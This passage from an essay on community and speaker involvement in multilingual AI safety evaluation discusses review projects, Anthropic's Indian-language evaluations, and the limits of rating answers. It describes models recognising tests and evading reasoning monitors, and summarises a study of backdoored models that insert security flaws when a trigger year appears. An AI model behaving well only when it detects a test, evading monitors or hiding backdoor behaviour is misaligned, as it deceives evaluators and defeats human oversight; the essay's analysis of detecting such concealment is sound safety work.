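Other problems did require local knowledge. Canada's reviewers assessed the Cantonese answers from the point of view of Hong Kong immigrants in Canada. One prompt was meant to test whether a model would help someone infringe the copyright in T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*, but that copyright had expired in Canada in 2016, so a refusal would have been unnecessary there. The French, Japanese, Korean and Farsi reviewers found that models often avoided blunt refusals, which would be impolite in those cultures.

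Some answers made so little sense that reviewers could hardly call them safe or unsafe. Asked in Telugu whether a man in Yokohama was someone's father, a model gave a confused biography of a film star, partly in English. The institutes added a "not applicable" label for such cases. Without this label, a model could look safe only because it was incompetent, and such a model might become more dangerous as its Telugu improved.

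The project depended on speakers mainly as reviewers. Most of the prompts came from existing English collections, and some from a Japanese one. The institutes chose languages in which they had fluent staff, so a community without anyone at a participating institute could not be included. In late 2024, Singapore's media regulator and the non-profit Humane Intelligence gave a larger group more freedom to look for faults. More than 350 people in nine countries probed four models for stereotypes in English and regional languages, according to the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages Evaluation Report*.

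### Karya's evaluations with Anthropic

Companies have a commercial reason to work with speakers in large markets. Anthropic described India as the second-largest market for its Claude chatbot when it opened an office in Bengaluru in February 2026. It said it had spent six months improving its training data in ten of the country's most widely spoken languages. It also announced that it was building new evaluations with Karya and the Collective Intelligence Project, covering fields such as agriculture and law. Help would come from experts at Indian non-profits such as Digital Green, which works with farmers, and Adalat AI, which works on access to the courts.

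Anthropic intends to publish the evaluations and use them to improve future models. This gives speakers a more direct way to influence development than when outsiders test a finished product. But the announcement describes tests of performance on local tasks and does not mention deception or other hidden behaviour. Evaluators could establish that Claude gives a farmer in Punjab sound advice about pests and still not know what it does in a long task that nobody checks.

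The announcement gives no results. Karya's *Evaluating AI Across Agriculture and Law Using Community and Expert Input* mentions the partnership alongside a total of 90,000 human evaluations of 30 models in ten Indian languages. Those numbers match Pariksha, an earlier study Karya worked on with Microsoft, so they probably don't describe the work with Anthropic.

### Why rating answers is not enough

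Testing a model's answers assumes that the model will behave the same way after the test, which may not be true if it can tell when it is being tested. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the system card, or safety report, for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, a model released in November 2026. According to the system card, the model showed more signs of knowing it was being tested, and in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning.

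A model can recognise a test and still behave as it would elsewhere, so such signs do not prove that it is hiding anything. But they make good results harder to interpret. Suppose that a model misbehaves in a share *p* of ordinary tasks, recognises a share *r* of tests, and always behaves well when it recognises one. Testers would then see:

misbehaviour in tests = *p* × (1 − *r*)

If the model misbehaves in 2% of ordinary tasks and never recognises a test, 1,000 test answers would contain about 20 bad ones. If it recognises 90% of tests and behaves well on those, they would contain about two. Hiring ten times as many speakers to rate ten times as many answers would make the estimate more precise, but it would still be about 0.2% instead of 2%.

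Hubinger and colleagues built models with this kind of hidden behaviour in *Sleeper Agents* (2024). They trained the models to write secure code when a prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave the year as 2024. Even an expert programmer who tested the models only with "2023" prompts would have found nothing wrong. Standard safety training did not reliably remove the behaviour. The researchers planted it deliberately, so the experiment does not show how often models develop such behaviour on their own, but it suggests that a community could adapt a free model to its language without removing a fault that was already there.

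Researchers can look for concealment by reading the reasoning a model writes before it answers. They can also search its internal activity for patterns linked to being tested, suppress those patterns and see whether its behaviour changes. This work requires computing power, specialised skills and access that companies seldom give outsiders. Anthropic says on its website that it is giving "employee-like access" to a team from METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced models, and that it is in early talks with several other organisations. METR was already a technical organisation, whereas few speaker communities have anyone who could use such access.

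### Four conditions that helped language projects

Speakers have been most useful in language projects under four conditions. They knew something the developers did not, as when Icelandic reviewers recognised that *kalkúnn* meant the bird and not the country. Somebody could read or hear the fault in the output. The people affected could be identified, at least roughly. The speakers also had something the developers needed, such as recordings or the ability to check a translation.

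| Condition | Stating how a model should behave | Testing it in a language | Detecting concealment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speakers know something developers do not | Yes for local customs and needs, less for risks at a large scale | Yes | Rarely |
| Faults show in the output | Partly; a bad answer is hard to trace to one rule | Usually | No, if the model behaves well during tests |
| The affected group can be identified | Yes for rules about one language, no for rules that affect everyone | Yes, though people may dispute who represents it | No, because anyone could be affected |
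| Speakers have something the developer needs | Little, apart from public legitimacy | Yes, especially in large markets | Possibly realistic test questions |

Testing in a language meets the conditions best. For simple checks, a developer may need only a few employees who speak the language rather than a whole community. But the Cantonese results depended on where the reviewers lived, and so few people cannot represent every region or way of life. The Collective Intelligence Project argues that users are the first to notice when a model does not fit their culture. It reports that a group in Sri Lanka has already tried a small version of the Samiksha process and found major gaps in how models performed there.

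Testing could also give a community some bargaining power. Te Hiku keeps its speech recognition test private, so developers cannot train a model on the answers. A community with a good private safety test could offer to run it in return for money or the developer's promise to fix any faults. This would work better for Hindi than for Hula, because a company with few customers who speak a language loses little by not testing its model in that language.

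The case for involving speakers in writing rules is stronger than the experiments so far suggest. OpenAI's point about dangers at a large scale is a good reason to limit public control over rules on political manipulation, but it doesn't apply to how a chatbot should address an elder or politely decline a request in Korean. Speakers know more about such questions than the company does, and they could have a binding vote on them without weakening any safeguard.

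The main obstacle is that a company doesn't depend on the participants' answer. OpenAI says one of its goals is to make its decisions more legitimate, and the public can in principle withhold that legitimacy. But 1,000 people who take part separately cannot refuse as a group, the way the owners of an archive can. An elected body or a national model programme would be better placed to insist.

### Could speakers still help to detect concealment?

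The best argument for involving speakers is that they could make tests harder for a model to recognise. A Telugu-speaking farmer is unlikely to type a stiff machine translation with American names, and a capable model may detect the mismatch. Questions like those in Samiksha, written by people who might really ask them, could look more like ordinary use. Speakers could also report suspicious behaviour after release, when a model is less likely to treat a prompt as a test. If a model reasons in their language, they could check whether the software that monitors its reasoning interprets that reasoning correctly.

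These contributions are plausible but largely untested, and they would need to be combined with technical work. The answer to a realistic question shows only what a model did on one occasion. Someone must still compare thousands of cases, examine the model's internal activity and rule out ordinary mistakes. If a company announced that 500 native speakers had approved a model, buyers might also be falsely reassured about hidden behaviour, which the speakers had no way to judge.

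Communities could instead decide who checks on their behalf. Te Hiku's language specialists stopped a faulty release partly because they worked alongside engineers who could investigate the cause. A health organisation that serves Kannada speakers could similarly refuse to deploy a chatbot until an independent auditor with access to the model had examined it. The organisation would need a say in choosing the auditor and a right to see the findings, but it would not need to understand the auditor's methods in detail. Developers now usually decide which outsiders get such access. A state government in India might be a large enough customer to change that, but Hula speakers would probably have to rely on conditions that a government or a larger group of buyers had negotiated.
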